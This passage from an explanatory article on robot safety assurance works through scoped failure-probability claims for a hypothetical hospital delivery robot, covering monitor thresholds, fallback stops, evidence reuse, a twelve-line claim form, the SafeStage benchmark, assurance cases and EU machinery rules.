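| False alarms in normal deliveries | 2% | 10% |
| Contacts after missed departures | 10 | 1 |
| Stops | 2,880 | 10,890 |
| Contacts caused by stops | 6 | 22 |
| **All these contacts** | **16** | **23** |

Without a monitor there would be 100 contacts, far more than with either monitor. But compared with the less sensitive monitor, the more sensitive one causes more additional contacts than it prevents. About 91% of its alarms are false, and staff may learn to ignore them or switch the monitor off. The right threshold therefore depends on how dangerous a stop is.

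Detection rates also depend on the conditions in which testers measured them. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) trains a program to predict during a run whether the robot will fail, and bounds the program's error rate. The guarantee covers new environments from the same distribution as the training environments. It no longer applies after the distribution shifts, which is when the hospital most needs the warnings.

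### When stopping is not safe

After an alarm, the robot needs a fallback, usually a stop. The terms come from road vehicles, where a minimal risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out that this manoeuvre can still leave an unacceptable risk. Some of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line. They judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions about how the vehicle behind would react.

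Brettin and colleagues' main example is an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and asks a remote operator to drive it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator loses control of the car in a place the automated system cannot handle. They therefore propose limiting the ODD to places where the vehicle can still reach a minimal risk condition by itself, using a separate system if necessary. A hospital that lets a remote operator steer its robot around a bed should likewise check, for every corridor with poor reception, that the robot can reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

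For other robots, the safe response depends on what they are doing:

- A legged robot halfway up a staircase will probably fall if it cuts power to its motors. Even standing still takes battery charge and working balance sensors, so walking to the nearest landing may be safer. Under the rule for remote driving, stairs belong in the ODD only if the robot can still reach a landing after every fault the claim covers.
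- An arm holding a glass bottle over a patient must not open its gripper when the power fails. A gripper that stays closed without power solves this, but it would also stay closed on a trapped finger, so staff need a way to release it by hand.
- An inspection robot in a nuclear store can stop without hitting anyone and still create a danger, if someone has to fetch it from a place with high radiation.

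The third case resembles a design in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025). The robot slows down when radiation exceeds a first threshold, and halts and waits for retrieval when it exceeds a second. It ignores operator commands in both modes to prevent unsafe overrides. An operator therefore can't drive the robot further into danger, but also can't move it to safety.

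After some faults, a robot should switch to a smaller ODD rather than stop. Brettin and colleagues describe work by Colwell and others in which a vehicle continues under narrower conditions after a sensor failure shortens its detection range. The hospital robot could finish its delivery at 0.3 m/s after losing its camera, provided the maker has tested it at that speed with only the laser scanner.

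The earlier rule counts every delivery that starts inside the ODD, so contacts during a fallback are also failures, including the 22 in the table that were caused by stops.

### Which changes invalidate the evidence

After a change, the quantities to recheck in the formula for the failure probability are the weights and the contact probabilities within conditions, because the change can affect either or both.

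| Change | Weights of the conditions | Contact probability within each condition | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gripper | Usually the same | Changes wherever reach, mass or grip matters | Results for driving with the arm folded, if the mass is similar |
| Retrained policy | Can change as people adapt to the robot | Unknown in every condition | The usage log and the scenario model |
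| New site | Change | Can change with the people and floors | Results for each condition, after checks at the new site |
| New season | Change, for example with more wet floors | Can change, for example with low sun | Last year's results for the same season, if robot and building are unchanged |

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose tracking departures from the stated conditions by attaching monitors to individual claims in the safety argument. One type checks an assumption, such as the accuracy of a sensor, and another tracks a confidence score against a threshold such as 0.95. A violation reopens the claim. After a software update or a persistent alarm, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use cost and importance to decide which evidence to renew first. They have not yet implemented the monitoring of a working robot. Their tool covers only the design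 stage, where it updates parts of the argument when verification results change.

For changed weights, *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) links monitoring directly to new tests. It tracks how often each class of input occurs in use and estimates the failure probability as

Σ pᵢ / (tᵢ + 2),

where tᵢ is the number of failure-free tests in class i. Suppose the hospital robot has completed 2,995 deliveries without contact in site A's proportions, about 30 of them past the doorway. The estimate is 0.00098 for site A and 0.0048 for site B. About 800 more contact-free deliveries, 465 in busy corridors and 337 past the doorway, would bring site B's estimate down to 0.001. The estimate is an average that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely before testing, so it is less strict than a 95% bound. But it shows where new tests help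 most, and none of them would be in empty corridors.

For conditions the robot has already met, the hospital can also reweight the old results, but Zhao recommends checking the effective sample size. When the 2,995 deliveries from site A are reweighted to estimate site B's rate, their effective sample size is only about 980, because the 10% of them in busy corridors or past the doorway carry half the weight.

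### Using old evidence in part

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it. Their example is an automated vehicle that stays in the same city but moves from winter to summer operation. Their method needs only a few statements of belief, not a full prior distribution, and it reports the lowest confidence compatible with those statements.

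In one example, the assessor is 80% confident, separately for each season, that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. She is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer. The claim is that the failure probability in summer is at most 0.001. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 extra summer scenarios would.

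Old evidence therefore still counts, but much less, and adding more of it eventually helps little. Most of the final 89.9% comes from the initial 80%, so the assessor has to justify that figure above all. The belief that summer is no worse also needs more support than a count of difficult scenarios. Suppose site A's busy corridors without a doorway fall from 9% to 4% of deliveries, while doorway passes rise from 1% to 5%. Difficult deliveries then fall from 10% to 9%, but the contact rate rises from 0.00047 to 0.00117.

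### Widening a claim in steps

A maker can also start with a narrow claim and extend it as records accumulate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) analyse this approach for automated vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They replace the usual claim about a failure rate with a claim about a limited future period, for example that the driving system will cause no accident in the next year.

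In the simplest version, the assessor gives a probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If this is 90%, a period without accidents supports 94% confidence that there will be none over a future period five times as long. For example, two accident-free months of pilot operation would support that confidence for the next ten months. If the initial probability is only 50%, a year without accidents supports 95% confidence for little more than the next two months.

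These figures assume a constant fleet. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet uses up the covered operation sooner, and the factor of five shrinks to 1.45 in calendar time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such staged deployment as a way to contain risk early while the evidence grows.

Bishop and colleagues also assume that the way people use the vehicles does not change. Their formula can justify more deliveries of the same kind, but not a new kind of corridor. When the proportions of conditions change, the ratio bound implies that the failure probability at most doubles if no condition's weight more than doubles in one step. To stay within a limit of 0.001 after each step to a new mix, a hospital could therefore require a 95% bound of 0.0005 before the step, which takes 5,990 contact-free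 deliveries. Moving from site A's mix to site B's takes four steps, with doorway passes rising from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and 10%. Keeping the total chance of error to 5% over all four steps requires 8,762 contact-free deliveries before each one.

The hospital robot would probably fail at the first step. With a contact rate of 0.00047, it has only a 6% chance of completing even 5,990 deliveries without touching anyone. Failure is the right outcome, because the robot's contact rate at site B would be almost three times the limit. The maker would have to improve how the robot handles the doorway and then collect new records for the improved version.

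Conditions that had no weight in the earlier scenario distribution need their own tests before the robot meets them in service. Brettin and colleagues describe a procedure by Hans and others for adding a region to a remotely driven vehicle's operational design domain. The service operator first checks local features such as speed limits, then predicts how often the connection will fail, and finally tests the connection, the vehicle and the remote driver. Monitoring continues after the region opens, and if anything changes, the vehicle goes into a minimal risk state until the operator has reassessed it. A hospital could open a new ward to its robot in the same way, starting with trips past a dummy before patients move in.

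## Writing a claim that matches its evidence

A robot safety claim needs to state at least the system, task, harmful event, conditions, limit and confidence. If the conditions aren't written down, a hospital can't tell when its corridors no longer match them. Testing with simulated people and imperfect sensors involves further choices that change the result, so a full form needs about twelve lines.

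### A form for the scoped claim

Suppose the maker of the hospital robot advertises, "Our delivery robot fails in fewer than one in 1,000 hospital runs." The table compares that sentence with a scoped claim for site A, using invented values.

| Line | One-line claim | Scoped claim |
|---|---|---|
| System version | "Our delivery robot" | One model, software release 4.2, top speed 1 m/s |
| Task | "Runs" | One delivery, from the pharmacy door to the ward desk |
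| Harmful event | "Fails" | Any contact with a person, including contact caused by an emergency stop |
| Permitted set | "Hospital" | Dry or wet floor, no carpet; load up to 40 kg, or 10 kg on a wet floor; corridor at least 2.0 m wide; lights on; no wheeled bed. Unlisted conditions are outside the claim. Every delivery that starts inside these limits counts. |
| Distribution and its source | Blank | 90% empty corridor, 9% busy, 1% busy with a blind doorway, from a log of 2,000 deliveries at site A |
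| Perturbation ranges and reading | Blank | Friction 0.15–0.60, measured at site A; the limit applies to the average over the range |
| Human model | Blank | Simulated adults who react to the robot and walk at 0.8–1.6 m/s; 10% step out without looking; no runners, children or wheelchair users |
| Sensing faults | Blank | Included: ordinary noise, glare. Excluded: component faults, deliberate interference |
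| Seeds and independent episodes | Blank | One trained network; 11,000 new configurations, drawn after the software was final, with one run each |
| Simulated or real | Blank | Simulated, plus 300 real doorway passes with a dummy, each with a matching simulation |
| Bound and confidence | "Fewer than one in 1,000" | Five contacts in 11,000 deliveries; at most 0.00096 per delivery with 95% confidence |
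| Expiry | Blank | New software, sensors or site; eight or more doorway passes in 300 deliveries; otherwise after 12 months |

The one-line claim covers five of the twelve lines, all vaguely. A brochure could use a short version of the scoped claim: "In simulated deliveries at site A, release 4.2 touches a person at most once in 1,000 deliveries (95% confidence), with working sensors and no children, wheelchair users or runners nearby." This is less attractive, but a buyer can immediately see what to ask about.

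The maker can't drop the word "simulated". Even if the simulator predicted every contact with the dummy in the 300 matched passes, it could still miss a contact in up to 1.0% of passes. Since 1% of deliveries pass the doorway, these misses could add 0.0001 contacts per delivery and raise the total to 0.00106, which is above the limit. About 700 matched passes without a miss would bring the total just below the limit, at 90% confidence because the calculation combines two 95% bounds. That result would apply only to the doorway, and only to people who behave like the dummy. The maker has no real tests of the busy corridor.

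The sensing line also reflects a choice about rare faults. A camera freeze that affects one delivery in 10,000 would appear only about once in the 11,000 draws, so the maker has to either report a separate figure from injected faults or explicitly exclude the freeze, as this form does.

The claim also excludes any conditions it doesn't list. The simulator contained no panes of glass, for example, so if the claim covered unlisted conditions, the maker would be promising something it never tested.

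### SafeStage in the same form

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot policies on 97 simulated tasks. Each task is built around a hazard and has at least one safe solution. In one, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate while a white bottle rests on the can. If the robot simply moves the can, the bottle falls, but an ordinary benchmark still records a success.

With the plain instruction, the policies completed 33.7% of runs, but only 9.8% of runs were both successful and safe.

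| Line | SafeStage |
|---|---|
| System version | Four named policies on one type of simulated arm |
| Task | 97 tasks with time limits of 50 to 90 seconds |
| Harmful event | Breaking the one safety rule assigned to the task |
| Permitted set | The 97 tasks, all with an active hazard |
| Distribution and its source | Blank; every task counts equally |
| Perturbation ranges and reading | Blank; three fixed scenes per task |
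| Human model | Blank; the hazards involve objects |
| Sensing faults | Blank |
| Seeds and independent episodes | Three scene seeds with ten runs each, so 11,640 runs in 291 scenes |
| Simulated or real | Simulated |
| Bound and confidence | Blank; standard deviations across the three seeds |
| Expiry | Blank |

Luo and colleagues built a diagnostic benchmark rather than making a safety claim, so most of these blanks are reasonable. The blanks matter when someone quotes the percentages as if they described robots in use.

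The results do support the work's main conclusion. About 71% of the successful runs broke the task's safety rule, so task success was poor evidence of safety in these scenes. The conclusion does not depend on an operating distribution, because it is only that success does not guarantee safety.

The same 71% doesn't predict how often a household robot would do damage. If scenes like these made up 2% of a robot's tasks, a share nobody has measured, and the robot broke the rule in 70% of them, they would contribute 1.4 violations per 100 tasks. The rate would also depend on the mix of hazards, because safe success ranged from 3.8% for hazards already present at the start to 17.1% for hazards during the movement.

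The 9.8% average safe success rate has a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points across three seeds, but all three used the same 97 tasks, so this figure doesn't show how much the result would vary with different tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of hazards, and each one always or never ended in safe success, the standard error would be 3.0 points, seven times as large. The average also combines four policies whose rates range from 2.2% for GR00T to 15.1% for Cosmos3, so it can differ widely from the rate of the policy a buyer receives.

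"Safe" also has a narrow meaning here, because each task has only one rule. A robot that obeys it but causes other damage can still score a safe success. The automatic check of that rule seems sound. Luo and colleagues compared it with human judgments of 240 videos, and their published rates work out to seven false alarms and two missed violations. They caution that viewers can overlook a brief contact.

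*SafeStage* also shows how much a safety claim depends on how it defines the harmful event. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that proposes levels of trustworthiness for robots, recommends reporting four outcomes. Luo and colleagues publish two of them directly, and subtraction gives the other two. In the right-hand column, the instruction also described the hazard and the precaution to take.

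| Outcome | Plain instruction | Instruction with a specific warning |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, rule kept | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Task completed, rule broken | 23.9% | 16.1% |
| Task failed, rule broken | 45.8% | 55.5% |
| Task failed, rule kept | 20.5% | 22.5% |

A safety claim should count every violation and report task success alongside it. The warning cut unsafe successes by a third, but total violations rose from 69.7% to 71.6% because the robot failed more often and broke the rule while failing. A developer who reported only unsafe successes could advertise the reduction and leave out the increase. Without task success, a robot that hardly does anything can also look safe. Luo and colleagues suspect this partly explains GR00T's low violation rate after placing objects.

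### How assurance cases word their conditions

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim to its evidence. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims by how their scope is limited.

A constrained claim holds only within stated operating limits. An envelope-constrained claim adds that the system detects when it has left those limits and moves to a safe state. For the hospital robot, the two might read:

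- *Constrained:* Release 4.2 touches a person in at most one of 1,000 deliveries that stay within the permitted set.
- *Envelope-constrained:* The same limit applies while the robot is within the permitted set, and if it leaves the set, it detects this and stops safely.

The second wording is more useful to the hospital, but it also requires the robot to detect departures and stop safely. A robot that can't sense a wet floor can't support that claim. Even with the less sensitive of the two monitors considered earlier, there were still 16 contacts per 100,000 deliveries, from missed departures and from stops the monitor triggered. Adding those 0.00016 contacts per delivery to the bound of 0.00096 gives 0.00112, so the robot would no longer meet the limit.

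Lee and colleagues also describe claims based on what a system is unable to do. A hardware governor that keeps the robot below 1 m/s supports such a claim. Inspecting the governor and trying to defeat it provides the evidence faster than counting deliveries would.

Another type of claim compares the system with a baseline, for example "at least as safe as release 4.1". In the literature they reviewed, such claims often leave out how well the baseline had been assessed. If nobody tested release 4.1, the comparison says little about how safe the system is. They also found that evidence often lacked details of its independence, coverage or age, and that at most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring in operation.

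Lee and colleagues say that conditional claims supported by empirical evidence are the most common form, but their own classification is less clear-cut. It lists 33 studies that explicitly assert safety without specific constraints and 26 that explicitly make constrained claims, with 20 studies in both groups.

Their example wordings give limits but no frequencies, so they suit worst-case claims better than claims about failure probability. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* goes further by including the task distribution in the top-level claim, along with the system version, the robot's body and tools, the operating domain, the acceptable risk and the authority structure. It rejects "indoor operation" as too broad because the label omits payload, tools, proximity to people and other variables that affect risk.

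The authority structure covers who may start, override or restart the robot, and under what supervision. The twelve-line form has no separate line for this, so if the hospital robot's results depend on a porter watching it, the maker should put the porter in the permitted set.

The survey's levels run from T0, no substantiated claim, to T5, a claim that its owners maintain as the system and its surroundings change. A level belongs to a particular system, task and setting, so one robot can have a high level in a pharmacy and a low one in a public lobby. The survey leaves numerical thresholds to future standards for each field, so a maker who advertises "T3" has not stated a failure probability.

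When a safety claim gives a perturbation range, the disturbance or the measurement should relate to a hazard, such as a collision or excessive force. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, accepts robustness as safety evidence only on that condition. "Completes 95% of deliveries on wet floors" is a robustness result, while "Stops within 0.42 m on a wet floor with a 10 kg load" is safety evidence because a person can step out 0.5 m ahead of the robot.

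Under this rule, most benchmark results for robot arms do not count as direct safety evidence because they measure task completion, but Kim and colleagues still allow them as indirect support. They also distinguish formal proofs, which hold only under their assumptions, from statistical bounds and results observed in particular tests. The *SafeStage* results are of the last kind. The hospital robot's 0.00096 is a statistical bound, and it also depends on its assumptions, above all on the simulator.

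### What makers have to disclose

European law requires some of the twelve lines. As of October 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. The hospital robot appears to fit this definition. The regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporarily used in laboratories, so it would not cover some of the robots in published experiments.

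The instructions for an autonomous mobile machine must specify the characteristics of its intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones, which corresponds to part of the permitted set. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must also operate in an enclosed, protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both. Where a supervisory function is relevant, the machine must not be able to operate while that function is inactive.

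Another provision requires self-propelled machinery to brake safely under all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions "allowed for", including the worst case they permit. If a maker allows wet floors and 40 kg loads without excluding the combination, it has to make the robot stop safely on a wet floor with a 40 kg load.

The regulation requires designers to prevent collisions with people while a machine drives itself to its charging station. The scoped claim above covers only trips from the pharmacy to the ward, so a contact on the way to the charger would not count against it. The maker needs a second claim for trips to the charger.

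None of these provisions on autonomous machines requires a failure probability, the frequency of each condition or a confidence level. But the regulation does require instructions for mobile machinery to give vibration values with their measurement uncertainty, and to describe the operating conditions and the method. A maker could report contacts in the same way.

Requirements specific to AI will come later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Commission still has to write them. They must apply by 2 August 2028, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

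The first edition of UL 4600, UL's American *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case, which is an argument built from claims rather than a list of facts. It uses road vehicles as its worked example and notes that many of its prompts (lists of points to consider) also apply to other ground vehicles.

According to UL, UL 4600 sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. The scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the prompt lists as non-exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add items for their own operational design domain (ODD). The scope includes foreseeable misuse, abuse and physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. The hospital robot's form excludes deliberate interference from its failure probability, so a safety case under UL 4600 would have to address that interference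 separately.

A hospital that wants all twelve lines will therefore probably have to ask for them in the purchase contract.

### Objections to scoped claims

A maker can narrow a claim until it is true but useless. Suppose the hospital robot's maker excludes the blind doorway from its claim. The remaining 99% of deliveries at site A have a contact rate of only 0.00027, but the excluded 1% account for 43% of all contacts. If the robot still drives past the doorway, the exclusion lowers the claimed rate without making anyone safer. If the route planner avoids the doorway, the exclusion matches how the robot operates, but the hospital's deliveries take longer routes.

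The form should therefore record how the robot or the hospital enforces each exclusion and what share of the hospital's intended deliveries the claim covers. If beds stand in the corridor during a fifth of those deliveries, a claim that excludes beds covers at most 80%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly says that restrictive safeguards cannot compensate for failing to provide the intended service. But a narrow claim can still be strong. The survey allows a simple industrial system with thorough evidence to reach T4, while a more general robot stays at T1.

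Long lists of conditions can also shift blame to the user. After an accident, the maker may cite the list and say that the floor was wet and the load too heavy. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021) defines intended use as use in accordance with the instructions, which seems to encourage this.

European law limits the tactic in two ways. Manufacturers must first eliminate or minimise hazards, then add protective measures, and only then inform users of the remaining risks, according to the passage reproduced on Certifico, a product compliance website. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they design the machine and write the instructions. A warning in the instructions about overloading the trolley is therefore a poor substitute for a built-in scale.

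A fair test of the remaining conditions is whether the person responsible can see and control them. Cleaners can close a corridor after mopping. A nurse can't tell that a camera has frozen, and an emergency button is little use to her if she has half a second to reach it. The maker should design the robot to handle conditions that the person responsible can't see or control, and should include the failures they cause in its failure count.

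Most people will not read the form's twelve lines, and patients and visitors will never see them, so a claim must not depend on these people having read them. The form is for the hospital's safety officer, who has to compare it with the building, and for whoever investigates an accident.

A digital version of the instructions could make her work easier, for example by applying her hospital's weights to the maker's contact probability for each condition. The Machinery Regulation allows digital instructions if users can save, print and download them throughout the machine's lifetime (Heuer-James and Schmeling, 2023, *New Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*).

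Finally, testers worry that full disclosure lets developers tune a robot to the test. With *SafeStage*, a developer could train on the 291 fixed scenes and raise the score without making the robot safer elsewhere. As with the randomly arranged shelves, testers can publish the rules and the distribution but hold back the configurations until the software is final. They can release the seeds afterwards so that others can check the result.

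Tuning a robot to the published distribution is mostly harmless, and even desirable, if that distribution matches the hospital. A developer who knows that 10% of deliveries at site B pass a blind doorway has a good reason to make the robot slow down there. The danger is in the cases the distribution omits. If no scenario includes a pane of glass, teaching the robot to recognise one won't improve its score. An independent evaluator can add such cases. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, independence matters most when developers choose the scenarios or interpret ambiguous results themselves.
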